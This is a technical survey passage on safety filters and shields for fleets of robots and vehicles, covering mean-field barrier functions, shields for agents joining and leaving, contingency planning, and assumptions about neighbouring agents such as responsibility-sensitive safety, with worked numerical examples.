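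The transmitter example is hard to extend to a fleet of robots for several reasons. The alphabet is finite, so engineers would have to round positions and speeds to a limited number of values. The agents also need an order in which those that affect one another stay close together. Cars in a lane have such an order, but robots moving freely on a plane do not, because two robots that are about to collide may be far apart in the word. Finally, no finite automaton can check certain simple rules. For example, checking "at most half of the agents may be on" requires storing a count that has no upper limit.

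### Controllers that vary in other ways

All of these methods assume many copies of one component or of a few kinds of component. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) drops that assumption, but its parameters are numbers such as the length of a track, not the number of agents. The software solves a few small cases, generalises the solutions into one program, and then tries to prove that program correct for all parameter values. If the proof fails, it adds the case that caused the failure and tries again.

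In the main example, a robot must keep travelling between the ends of a track while wind pushes it by up to one step. The software first solves the problem for a track from 0 to 2 and another from 1 to 3. Because both tracks are two steps long, a rule for moving left that refers to the wrong end fits them as well as the correct rule does. With the wrong rule, the robot would never reach the left end of a track from 1 to 5. A third case exposes the error, and the software finds a correct program in 3.8 seconds.

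The method solved 29 of 31 test problems within five minutes each. But the number of variables is fixed, so every added agent creates a new problem. The simplest version of a resource distribution task took 4.2 seconds with two consumers, 12.8 with three and 31.7 with four. The method could be more useful for agents that differ in some measurable way, such as cars and lorries with different brakes. But the rules must be linear, and braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

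Language models can also propose controllers for any number of components. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), reasoning models wrote hardware designs for 57 specifications of variable size. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 35 on average, and about 38 after it received counterexamples from a verification tool, while GPT-5.5 solved about 36 with or without them. A design counted as solved if the tool found no error up to the largest size used in a synthesis competition. For one of the designs that size was 27 clients, so it could still fail with 28. If someone proved a cutoff of 27 or less for that kind of design, the same tests would prove it correct for every number of clients.

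## Can a filter limit the population instead of each agent?

A population-level filter can check a rule such as "at most half of the agents may be on", which a finite automaton can't. The filter tracks the share of agents in each state and limits how those shares change, without tracking which agent is in which state. Researchers also call this approach mean-field, a term from physics.

Suppose a warehouse allows at most 10 percent of its robots in the loading bay at once. If the robots are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which of them are there. A map of robot density across the floor is enough to check the rule, and the map has the same form for 100 robots as for 10,000.

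### A barrier on a distribution

Let ρ(x) be the share of the population per square metre at point x, so that ρ adds up to 1 over the whole floor, and let u(x) be the velocity of the robots at x. Robots don't appear or vanish, so the density at a point changes only because robots move:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρu)

The term ∇·(ρu) is the net flow out of a small area around x, per square metre. For a bay B with limit ε, the barrier is the unused part of the limit:

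H(ρ) = ε − ∫_B ρ dx

Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, use this functional to keep a swarm out of an obstacle. Its rate of change follows from the first equation:

dH/dt = ∫_B ∇·(ρu) dx

Flows between neighbouring areas inside the bay cancel, so the integral is simply the share leaving the bay per second minus the share entering. The ordinary barrier condition, dH/dt ≥ −γH, therefore becomes:

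share entering per second − share leaving per second ≤ γ(ε − share inside)

If 8 percent of the robots are inside, the limit is 10 percent and γ is 1 per second, the net inflow may be at most 2 percent of the population per second, which is 2 robots per second in a fleet of 100 and 200 in a fleet of 10,000. Wu Fung and Nurbekyan (2024) introduced barriers of this kind in *Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* and used the same argument as for a single agent to prove that H then never becomes negative.

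A real fleet consists of separate points, and its share jumps by a whole robot whenever one crosses the edge of the bay. A filter can prepare for this by counting robots gradually. Let the weight w be 1 inside the bay and fall evenly to 0 across a strip 2 metres wide around it. (A real design would round off the corners of this function.) The filter then limits the average weight S of all n robots:

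(1/n) Σ ∇w(x_i)·u_i ≤ γ(ε − S)

Suppose 3 of 100 robots are in the bay and 10 are in the strip, with an average weight of 0.5, so S is 8 percent. All ten propose to drive towards the bay at 1 metre per second. Their weight rises by 0.5 per metre, so S would grow by 5 percentage points per second, but the condition allows only 2. The smallest correction that satisfies the condition slows each of the ten to 0.4 metres per second and leaves the other 90 alone. With 10,000 robots, 300 of them in the bay and 1,000 in the strip, the corrected speed would be the same.

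The weighted share is never smaller than the true share, so the true share also stays below 10 percent. This holds for an actual fleet of any size, as long as the filter measures every robot's position and corrects the robots without delay.

### Three versions of the population barrier

In 2024, Wu Fung and Nurbekyan applied their barrier to a swarm that must avoid a moving object. They measured the distance between the swarm and the object with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares distributions using a similarity score for pairs of states. Its square is the average similarity within the swarm, plus the object's similarity to itself, minus twice the average similarity between the swarm and the object. A single condition replaced the roughly n² conditions of a pairwise filter. In simulations with up to 200 agents, the distance stayed above its limit, and the same barrier with its sign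 reversed kept a swarm close to a moving target. Tracking the target required much smaller time steps because the filter had to intervene more often.

A single agent has little effect on an average of this kind. If the similarity score is 1 for identical states and close to 0 for distant ones, a swarm far from the object has a squared distance of at least 1. When one of 200 agents leaves the swarm and hits the object, the squared distance changes by at most 0.02.

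Gao and colleagues made the limit local by using a barrier that returns a function of position instead of one number. They therefore define it on a Banach space, a kind of space whose elements can be functions. One barrier can then cap the density at every point, and the closer the density at a point is to the cap, the more slowly it may rise. In one simulation, a swarm moved along a line through a stretch 4 units long where the cap was 0.2, so at most 80 percent of the swarm could be there at once. The filter slowed the swarm and spread it out before the stretch, and the swarm still reached its target.

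The filter also has a version that runs without a central computer. Each agent collects the positions of others within a distance 2r, replaces each position with a small bump, and adds up the bumps to estimate the density nearby. It then corrects its own velocity. For a cap on density, the conditions separate completely, so each agent can solve its own. For a limit on the whole population, neighbours exchange messages to shift parts of the allowance between them, as robots can with pairwise limits. The limit holds even if they stop negotiating early.

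In the simulation of this version, the agents spread out as intended, but some could not gather where the target density was higher than the cap. The proof shows that the agents' velocities approach the ideal ones as the population grows and r shrinks, but it does not give the size of the error for a particular number of agents. Each agent also has to know the total number of agents, because it divides a count by that number to get a share.

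Both of these methods work most naturally when an action changes the limited quantity at once. An agent with inertia sets its acceleration, which affects positions only later. Wu Fung and Nurbekyan's first barrier could be used with such agents because its similarity score could include velocity, but it could not directly limit positions alone. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung (2026), in *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions*, solve this by applying the barrier condition twice. They define a second quantity,

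H₁ = dH/dt + γ₁H

and require dH₁/dt ≥ −γ₂H₁. If H and H₁ both start at zero or above, both stay there. With γ₁ and γ₂ equal to 2 per second, as in their tests, the condition is:

d²H/dt² + 4 dH/dt + 4H ≥ 0

If the bay's share is 2 percentage points below its limit and rising by 3 points per second, the rise must slow by at least 4 points per second every second. If the share is already rising by 5 points per second, H₁ is negative and the guarantee doesn't apply, much as a car may already be too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

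The tests used 100 simulated agents on a plane. In the first test, the agents had to travel past a disk of radius 1. One barrier limited their average proximity to the disk to 0.001, and another limited crowding. Unfiltered agents drove through the disk, while filtered agents went around it. In the second test, the filter made the swarm follow a target around a figure of eight, although the controller alone would have left it standing still.

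Nurbekyan and Wu Fung report a smallest distance to the disk of one millionth of a unit. This number is probably a value of the barrier rather than a distance, because with their settings a single agent at the disk's edge would raise the average proximity to about 0.0017, which is above the limit. The simulations also did not bound acceleration. Because real motors can produce only limited acceleration, there may be states in which they cannot satisfy the condition, and the paper leaves that question open.

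### Which computations still grow

A population limit always adds one condition, but that condition has to be evaluated. The table shows what the method used in the disk test would need for a larger team, calculated with the same set-up, in which 256 points represent the disk.

| Quantity | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for one population limit | 1 | 1 |
| Conditions for pairwise distances | 4,950 | about 50 million |
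| Terms in the share of agents in a region | 100 | 10,000 |
| Terms in the proximity to the disk | 25,600 | 2.56 million |
| Terms in the crowding score | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Accelerations to choose, one per agent | 100 | 10,000 |
| Accelerations to choose, one per grid node | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The limit on a share keeps the work per agent constant as the team grows. Once a computer has added up the weights and broadcast one correction factor, each agent can adjust its own action. The crowding score compares every agent with every other, so the work per agent grows with the team. Gao and colleagues avoid this growth by giving each bump a finite width, which works as long as neighbourhoods don't become too crowded.

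The last row is for a variant in which Nurbekyan and Wu Fung chose accelerations at the nodes of a fixed grid and interpolated between them. The grid's size doesn't depend on the number of agents, but it depends heavily on the number of coordinates. They used 20 steps for each position coordinate and 5 for each velocity coordinate, or 10,000 nodes for motion on a plane. Drones moving in three dimensions would need a million nodes at the same resolution.

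### Limits that apply during training

Safe mean-field reinforcement learning puts the limit into the training objective instead. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy for a representative agent in an infinite population of identical agents. At every step, the predicted distribution μ must satisfy h(μ) ≥ C, where h could measure how evenly the agents are spread. The training software adds this term to the reward:

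λ log(h(μ) − C)

With λ equal to 1, the term is 0 when the distribution is 1 unit inside the limit, −2.3 at 0.1 units and −4.6 at 0.01 units. It falls without bound as the distribution approaches the limit, so training favours policies that keep the distribution well inside it.

The algorithm also has to learn how agents move, so its early predictions can be wrong. It estimates how far the true distribution could be from the predicted one and tightens the limit by a matching margin. This margin shrinks as the algorithm collects more data. If the uncertainty estimates are right, the true distribution stays within the limit with high probability.

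Jusup and colleagues tested this in a simulation of taxis in Shenzhen. They measured the taxis' spread by entropy, which is highest when taxis are evenly distributed, and required at least 85 percent of the maximum. The entropy of passenger demand is only 67 percent of the maximum, so a policy that followed demand violated the requirement. The constrained policy met it throughout, and after 80 simulated days it performed about as well as a policy trained with full knowledge of how taxis move.

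*Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2025) develops the application further. Its policy chooses every 20 minutes which vacant vehicles to send elsewhere, and the limit applies only to available vehicles in areas where vehicles can operate. The policy takes as inputs a vehicle's position, the distribution of the fleet, and demand per vehicle. A change in fleet size therefore changes the inputs but doesn't require a change to the network.

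The researchers trained it in under an hour on the infinite population, then ran it with 18,000 simulated vehicles. It computed their moves in less than 0.06 seconds on a graphics card, while two conventional planning methods took 12 and 19 minutes on an ordinary processor. Raising the required spread from zero to half the maximum reduced vehicle utilisation by less than 5 percent in the best case. The policies also kept vehicles available across the city when the researchers changed the timing of demand.

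These policies are not runtime filters, because after training nothing checks a proposed set of moves against the limit or replaces a set that would break it. The policy takes the distribution as an input, so it can react to an unusual one, but how well it reacts depends on its training. The network passes the reuse test, and a runtime filter could be added after it. The guarantee is harder to extend to small fleets. The 2025 study divided the usable part of the city into 471 zones, and 100 vehicles could occupy at most 100 of them under any policy.

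### How far a finite population strays from the prediction

Even a large fleet never matches the predicted distribution exactly. According to theoretical results that Jusup and colleagues cite, the resulting error in the policy's performance is on the order of 1/√L for L agents, so a fleet four times as large has about half the error.

Suppose a trained policy sends each robot into the loading bay with probability 0.08 in any given period, and the limit is 10 percent of the fleet. The predicted share is below the limit, but in a fleet of 100 the number of robots in the bay varies around 8 with a standard deviation of 2.7. The binomial distribution gives a 17.6 percent chance of 11 or more. To reduce this to about 1 percent, the designer would have to aim for 5 percent instead of 8. A fleet of 1,000 needs no such change, so the right safety margin depends on the size of the fleet.

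This calculation assumes that the robots decide independently. The taxi model also gives each vehicle its own random disturbance, and these average out in a large fleet. But mean-field methods give every agent the same policy, so agents may react in the same way to the same information. Copies of a language model may do this too. Suppose a lorry arrives in 20 percent of periods and every robot receives a message about it. If each robot enters the bay with probability 0.16 when a lorry arrives and 0.06 when none does, the average probability is still 0.08.

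| Robots | Limit exceeded, independent decisions | Limit exceeded, shared message | Limit exceeded, all robots copy one decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 21.8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 8% |
| 10,000 | less than one in a trillion | 20.0% | 8% |

With a shared message, a larger fleet is hardly safer. Whenever the lorry is there, the share of robots in the bay is close to 16 percent, and adding robots only makes this more certain. The correlation between any two robots in this example is about 0.02, which would be easy to miss in tests with a few robots. If all robots copy one decision, they exceed the limit less often, but when they do, the whole fleet is in the bay.

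When the lorry arrives, a filter that measures the actual share at runtime detects the rise and slows the robots at the edge of the bay, whatever made them come. A policy that met the limit only on average during training lacks this protection.

### A safe distribution can contain a collision

A population limit guarantees little about any particular agent. Gao and colleagues show that if agents are independent draws from a distribution, a limit ε on the share of agents inside an obstacle means that each agent has at most probability ε of being there. With ε at 1 percent, a fleet of 100 could have one agent inside the obstacle on average. They likewise express distances between agents as the probability that two randomly chosen agents are too close.

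That probability can be tiny and still allow many collisions, because a fleet contains so many pairs. Suppose 100 robots must stay at least 1 metre apart on a warehouse floor of 100 by 100 metres. Even with a uniform distribution, two robots placed independently have a probability of about 0.0003 of being too close. There are 4,950 pairs, so on average 1.6 of them are too close, and the chance of at least one such pair is about 79 percent. With 1,000 robots on the same floor, the distribution is identical, but the average rises to 157 pairs.

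In Nurbekyan and Wu Fung's disk test, the limit happened to be strict enough to keep all 100 agents out of the disk. With 1,000 agents, each counts for a tenth as much, so an agent at the centre of the disk would use only about 37 percent of the limit, and two agents could be there without exceeding it. The proof of the population limit still holds with 1,000 agents, but the limit no longer protects individual agents. The crowding limit didn't protect them even with 100 agents, since two agents in exactly the same place add only 0.0002 to a score that may reach 0.35. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung state that their results don't establish a minimum distance between every pair of agents.

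Engineers can combine population-level control with a filter for individual agents. Seo and Lee (2025), in *Collision-Aware Density-Driven Control of Multi-Agent Systems via Control Barrier Functions*, steer a team towards a desired distribution over an area and use ordinary barrier functions to avoid collisions. In their simulations, the agents did not collide and covered the area more efficiently than with an earlier method.

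For robots that can stop instantly, a limit on the share of robots in a bay is always compatible with pairwise distance limits, because standing still satisfies both. One optimisation should enforce them together, since a robot that swerves to avoid a neighbour could otherwise end up in a full bay. For robots with inertia, the limits can conflict, because a robot may have to brake to keep the bay below its limit when the robot behind it is too close to stop.

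## How do agents enter and leave while the filter is running?

A filter that is correct for both ten and eleven agents can still fail when the eleventh arrives, because the new agent may start in a state from which no action is safe. A shield guarantees safety only for runs that start in the winning region, and Brorholt and colleagues call it hopeless to ensure safety from anywhere else. The filter does not control the new state that an arrival creates, so that state may lie outside the winning region.

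This can happen in their platoon. Suppose every car is driving at 10 m/s and a new one approaches from behind at 20 m/s. The new car needs a gap of more than (30² − 20²)/4 = 125 metres, according to the platoon's braking formula. If it joins at 100 metres and the car ahead brakes for as long as it can, the two collide even if the new car brakes at once. The table is the right one for eleven cars, but it has no allowed action for this state.

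Leaving is usually easier than entering. Let f, m and l be the speeds of three successive cars, with 10 added to each as before. The two gaps between them exceed (f² − m²)/4 and (m² − l²)/4. If the middle car leaves, the gaps merge into one that exceeds (f² − l²)/4, as the remaining two cars require. But if both gaps were 120 metres, the merged gap is 240, which exceeds the platoon's upper limit of 200. A departure can also break a promise, as in the task with doors and pressure plates, where a runner loses its way back if the agent holding the door leaves the team.

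### Asking to cross a border

In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had agents ask before entering. In the six-cell corridor, one shield guards cells 1 to 3 and another guards cells 4 to 6, whichever robots are in them. Engineers compute each shield in advance for a maximum number of agents and include "join" and "leave" among the possible actions. Because the safety game then covers every combination of requests, an arrival doesn't require a new shield.

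Suppose blue is in cell 3 and wants to stay, while orange is in cell 4 and wants to move left. The software handles the request in three stages:

1. It finds the shield responsible for each robot. Orange's move crosses the border, so it becomes "leave" for the right-hand shield and "join" for the left-hand one.
2. Each shield checks its own region. The right-hand shield accepts "leave", but the left-hand shield changes (stay, join) to (stay, stay), because both robots would otherwise be in cell 3.
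3. The software compares the answers. A robot may cross only if both shields agree, so orange stays in cell 4 and receives a penalty.

Refusing a robot entry must also be safe for the robots behind it. Suppose green is in cell 5 and wants to follow orange into cell 4. The right-hand shield has no information about the other region, so it must hold green in cell 5 until orange has left, in case orange is turned back. A joint shield would let both robots move at once if cell 3 were free.

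These delays hurt performance even with two robots. On the four grid maps used for the joint shield, factored shields that each covered a 3 × 3 block of cells also prevented every collision, but the robots took between 0.3 and 2.1 more steps on average than under the joint shield. On the MIT map, their average reward was 38, compared with 74 under the joint shield.

Factored shields could also handle four agents, which was too many for a joint shield. The agents learned to reach targets on a plane, where each shield covered a block of 5 × 5 positions. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in the "cross" task and 14,419 times in the "antipodal" task. Shielded agents had no collisions in either task, but they earned lower rewards than unshielded agents in the antipodal task.

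Brorholt and colleagues object that factored shields help little unless very few agents ever interact. This is because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents a shield covers. In a block of 5 × 5 positions, each agent is in one of 25 places or outside, so a shield for k agents has to cover about 26ᵏ combinations. That is 676 for two agents, about 457,000 for four and about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ for ten. Agents elsewhere on the map don't increase this number. The shields therefore pass all three tests as long as no region has to hold more agents than its maximum. Any further agent has to wait outside.

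A robot that enters the map through a door could use the same procedure by sending the shield there a request to join. But waiting is only safe for robots that can stop at once, so a vehicle with momentum would have to send its request well before it reached the border.

### Shields that merge when agents meet

Agents wait at a border because neither shield covers both sides. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states it could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close to each other, the software computes one shield for the group, and when they separate, it splits the group. It also computes a new shield when an agent is about to leave the states covered by the old one.

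In grid tests with four robots, dynamic and factored shields both prevented all collisions, but robots with dynamic shields needed fewer steps. In a continuous simulation with a known model, teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents also had no collisions. Teams of 12 that learned only from penalties averaged between 27 and 44 collisions, depending on the task and learning algorithm. However, if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a joint shield, which requires the same exponential computation as before.

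The limited lookahead also weakens the guarantee, for the same reason that a car filtered by a one-step barrier condition can brake too late. At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 100 metres to stop. But a shield that checks only the next three seconds classifies the car as safe 60 metres from a parked car, because it would cover only 51 metres in that time if it braked at once. When the software computes the next shield, there may be no safe action left.

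Brorholt and colleagues make this objection more generally, saying that shields with a k-step lookahead do not guarantee safety at all later times. Xiao and colleagues give a safety proof, but it doesn't show that each shield ends in a state from which the next one can keep the agents safe.

Another test used shields with a learned model of how agents move. The safety rate stayed above 90 percent as the team grew from four to eight agents, but was no longer perfect. The agents in this test also had no brake action, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from errors in the model.

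### Recovering from an unsafe arrival

A lookahead is more reliable if every plan must end in a state from which the agents can stay safe. The distributed predictive barrier functions that Ohnemus and colleagues published in March 2026 add this condition and also allow an agent to join in an unsafe state if the team can recover.

Each agent i has a local certificate h_i, which is zero inside its safe set and positive outside. A larger value is therefore worse, the reverse of the earlier barrier functions. From one step to the next, suitable actions must exist that satisfy:

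h_i(next) ≤ h_i(now) − Δ_i + β_i

Here Δ_i is the improvement required of an agent outside its safe set, and β_i is an allowance that depends on its neighbours. The agents' allowances must add up to zero or less, so one agent may get worse if others improve by more. The sum of the certificates still falls until every agent is safe. Once every certificate is zero, the agents can keep them all at zero.

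For example, suppose a car has joined too close to the one ahead, and the certificate values of three cars from front to back are 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The middle car speeds up to make room, which brings it closer to the front car and raises its value to 0.3. The rear car's value falls to 0.3, so the total drops from 0.8 to 0.6. A rule that required every car to improve at every step would forbid the middle car's move.

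The certificates alone guarantee recovery only if their total starts below a limit, γ_f. To recover from more states, the filter also predicts the next N steps and solves two optimisation problems at every step:

- The agents find a joint plan with the smallest total violation of the limits. A violation at the end of the plan counts most heavily.
- They then choose the actions closest to the proposed ones that can be continued without exceeding the violations in that plan.

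The agents solve both problems by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If the certificates total at most γ_f in the plan's final state, the team can recover from that state.

When an agent asks to join or leave, the software first recomputes the certificates for the agents affected. If there are only a few possible teams, it can do this before operation begins. The new team then solves the first optimisation problem once and makes two checks:

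- Recovery: do the certificates at the end of the plan add up to at most γ_f?
- Violation: does every agent stay within the temporary violations that it has agreed to tolerate?

If either check fails, the team rejects the request. The recovery check requires a sum over the whole team, but only once per change. Agents can avoid computing this sum if each keeps its own value below γ_f divided by the number of agents. With 40 agents, each could use only a fortieth of the limit, so the team would reject some requests that the full check would accept.

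Ohnemus and colleagues tested the filter on four miniature race cars. The cars were meant to drive at 0.5 m/s and stay 1 metre apart, with distances between 0.8 and 1.4 metres allowed, but their controllers aimed for 1.5 m/s, above the speed limit of 0.9 m/s. A car braking at the maximum rate of 0.5 m/s² from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s gains a metre on a platoon moving at 0.5 m/s. To keep the minimum distance without help from the others, it would have to join at least 1.8 metres behind.

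| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | Cars 0, 1 and 2 drive as a platoon, with car 0 in front |
| About 47 s | Car 3 approaches fast from behind and joins shortly before it would have collided |
| About 59 s | Car 0 leaves the front and stops beside the track |
| About 78 s | Car 0 approaches fast from behind and joins at the rear |

After both arrivals, cars temporarily broke the distance and speed limits, then returned to safe operation without a collision. Ohnemus and colleagues say these violations were unavoidable, and that a standard predictive filter would have found no solution. The experiment shows that the filter can recover from difficult arrivals, but it doesn't test whether the protocol rejects impossible ones, because the researchers switched off the admission checks and accepted every request. They report that both checks would have passed, although the certificates had not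 been designed to respect each car's tolerance for violations. Simple hand-written controllers supplied the cars' commands, and one central solver did the computation.

In simulation, teams of 5 and 40 cars recovered even though two cars started out touching the cars ahead of them and every controller commanded full acceleration. The estimated computing time stayed about the same as the team grew, assuming that all agents computed in parallel and messages took no time. For real vehicles, the distance limit needs enough margin that cars can break the limit temporarily without colliding.

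### Entering only where there is room to stop

Contingency planning does not accept temporary violations. Each vehicle reserves enough space to stop, and a new vehicle may join only if its space overlaps with nobody else's. Studt and Schildbach (2026), in *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance*, developed the method for agents that can see each other's current states but don't communicate. (MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.)

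At every step, a vehicle makes two plans that begin with the same action. The nominal plan takes it towards its destination, while the contingency plan stops it inside its reserved space, called a safe set. Vehicles that stay inside separate safe sets cannot collide. The vehicle carries out only the first action before it plans again. If it finds no better plan, it can continue with the previous contingency plan, which serves the same purpose as the shared braking fallback of Xu and colleagues.

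A common rule determines the size of a safe set from a vehicle's speed. In a later test by the same researchers, the set was a disc whose radius was the sum of the vehicle's own radius, the distance covered in one step at full acceleration, and the braking distance. At the top speed of 3 m/s, the disc's radius is 0.4 + 0.6 + 2.25 = 3.25 metres, while for a stationary vehicle it is only 0.43 metres. A new vehicle can therefore fit into a much smaller space if it arrives slowly. Two vehicles at top speed must be 6.5 metres apart when one of them joins, but two stationary ones need only 0.86 metres.

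Vehicles already in the system can come closer than this, so their discs may start to overlap. In the original method, a vehicle then keeps its old safe set until it can move to a new one without overlap. This makes arrivals difficult, because a new vehicle wasn't present for the earlier steps and can't determine where these old sets are. It must stay outside the largest area each one could occupy, which is a disc of radius 6.1 metres with the figures above. If it can't find room outside all these areas, it has to wait. In a simulation, three agents joined and one left without a collision.

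*Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (Studt and Schildbach, 2026) reduced the space that a new vehicle has to avoid. While two vehicles' discs are separate, each vehicle computes a dividing line halfway between them. If the discs later overlap, each vehicle stays on its own side of the last line it computed. A vehicle's safe set now always lies within its current disc, so a new vehicle can avoid that disc, whose radius is at most 3.25 metres, without knowing what happened before.

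A new vehicle can join only if it has a feasible plan and its safe set does not overlap with any other vehicle's. All vehicles must also continue to detect every neighbour whose disc could overlap with their own. When a vehicle leaves, the others stop taking it into account, and their existing contingency plans remain valid.

Studt and Schildbach tested this method at a simulated four-way intersection. A new vehicle entered every two seconds if there was enough room, and the other vehicles had no information about whether it would turn or go straight. All 50 vehicles reached their exits. No two vehicles' centres came closer than 1.026 metres, and a collision would have required a distance of less than 0.8 metres.

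The rule for computing safe sets and the proof stay the same for any number of vehicles. The work per vehicle is also limited, because fewer than 300 vehicles of this size can fit within the sensing range of 6.5 metres. The method therefore passes all three tests, but only if every vehicle follows the common rules and the models are exact. It also doesn't guarantee that a vehicle reaches its destination, since others may block the way permanently.

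In these tests, the planner chose the actions itself and did not correct a learned policy. An engineer could turn it into a filter by replacing the nominal plan with the policy's proposed action and looking for the action closest to that proposal that still has a contingency plan. The safety proof should still hold, because it relies only on the contingency plan.

### What the computer has to solve again

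The methods differ in how much work they do in advance and how much they leave for the moment when an agent arrives.

| Method | What stays fixed | What changes when an agent joins or leaves | What the computer does at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored shields | The table for each region | Only which shield is responsible for the agent | Looks up actions and matches requests to join and leave |
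| Dynamic shields | The safety property and the model | The shield for each affected group | Groups the agents and recomputes any shield that has expired |
| Distributed predictive barriers | The form of the two optimisation problems | The certificates of affected agents | Solves both problems across the team |
| Contingency planning | The rule that turns a state into a safe set | The list of neighbours | Computes each vehicle's safe set and its two plans |

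Distributed predictive barriers therefore pass the strict reuse test only if engineers have prepared certificates for the new team in advance. But they can accept some agents that contingency planning would keep out.

A rejected agent still needs a safe place to wait. A warehouse robot can stand outside the door, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. For vehicles that can't stop, Studt and Schildbach suggest that the contingency plan end in a set of states where the vehicle can remain indefinitely, instead of at a standstill. For an aircraft, this could be a circle large enough to fly around until there is room to enter.

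## What do the filters assume about how other agents behave?

Contingency planning keeps vehicles apart only if they all follow the common rules, but a warehouse may also have robots from another supplier or forklifts with human drivers. Every filter must assume something about how such neighbours behave. A stronger assumption rules out more of what a neighbour might do, so the filter can allow more actions, but the assumption is also more likely to be false.

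The pairwise distance rule shows how much can depend on this. Take two agents 2 metres apart, with a minimum distance D of 1 metre and γ equal to 1 per second, so that h is 3. Suppose one has no filter and approaches at 1 metre per second. If the filtered agent approaches at speed a, h changes at a rate of −4(a + 1), so the barrier condition becomes:

−4(a + 1) ≥ −3

This gives a ≤ −0.25, so the filtered agent must retreat at 0.25 metres per second or faster. But its half-share rule, which leaves the other half of the condition to the neighbour, still lets it advance at 0.375 metres per second. If it keeps advancing as fast as the rule allows, the agents come within 1 metre of each other after about 0.84 seconds. The rule then makes the agent back away, but too slowly to match the neighbour's speed until the two are 0.24 metres apart.

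A more cautious filter could assume that any neighbour may approach at 1 metre per second. This keeps the agent safe as long as it has room to retreat and can move as fast as the neighbour. But the agent could then never come closer than 2.41 metres to any robot, even a parked one.

The table applies the same condition under five assumptions, from weakest to strongest, for a neighbour whose motors can reach 2 metres per second.

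| Assumption about the neighbour | What the agent may do at 2 metres | What engineers must check |
|---|---|---|
| It may do anything physically possible | Must retreat at 1.25 m/s | The motors |
| It stays below 1 m/s | Must retreat at 0.25 m/s | The speed limit |
| It gives way by stopping | May approach at 0.75 m/s | That it obeys the rule |
| It carries the same filter | May approach at 0.375 m/s | That its filter is working |
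| It stands still with probability 99 percent and otherwise approaches at 1 m/s | May approach at 0.75 m/s, with a 1 percent risk of breaking the condition | The probabilities |

The order is approximate. A probability model describes behaviour in the most detail, but it may include actions that a shared filter would block. The shared filter also gives this agent less freedom than the right-of-way rule does, because of the equal split.

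### Which assumptions can engineers check?

If a filter assumes that other agents may do anything physically possible, engineers only need to know what the hardware can do. The assumption holds whichever neural network controls the agents, even after retraining. But a car surrounded by motorway traffic can't prevent other cars from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wrote in a 2017 paper on road safety that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

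Engineers can enforce a limit on an agent's actions by capping its network's output. A speed limiter, for instance, reduces any command above 1 metre per second to that speed. A limit on where an agent may go, such as keeping orange in cells 3 to 6, requires a device that also tracks the agent's position, and such a device is already a simple filter. If a neighbouring agent belongs to someone else, engineers can only measure what it does or rely on what its owner tells them.

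Some methods exclude actions by other agents based on who would be to blame for an accident. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes one that calculates the areas other road users could reach without doing anything that would make them solely responsible for an accident.

A right-of-way rule refers to positions and speeds, so an observer can check compliance without looking inside the agent's network. However, past compliance doesn't prove that the agent will obey the rule in new situations. Proving that it will is usually impractical for a large network, so it is safer to build the rule into the agent's filter.

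When neighbouring agents also run the filter, the safety proof doesn't depend on what their networks have learned. In the platoon, car 2 relies on car 1's shield, whatever policy car 1 has learned. Engineers still have to confirm that the neighbour's filter is switched on and has an accurate model of the neighbour's brakes. An operator can check this for its own fleet, but it can't tell whether another car has a filter by watching it drive, because an unfiltered car may drive just as carefully until something unusual happens.

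### A rule for any number of vehicles

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, set out a full system of such rules. They call it responsibility-sensitive safety, or RSS. It gives a mathematical form to the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS has five basic rules:

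- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b_min is the minimum braking it must then apply. The front car may brake at up to b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

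*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ, 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b_min and 8 m/s² for b_max. If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the rear car covers 6.1 metres before it reacts and another 53.0 metres while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the required gap is 34.1 metres.

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must make a "proper response" under RSS. It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car that does this never hits the one ahead, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *b_max*.

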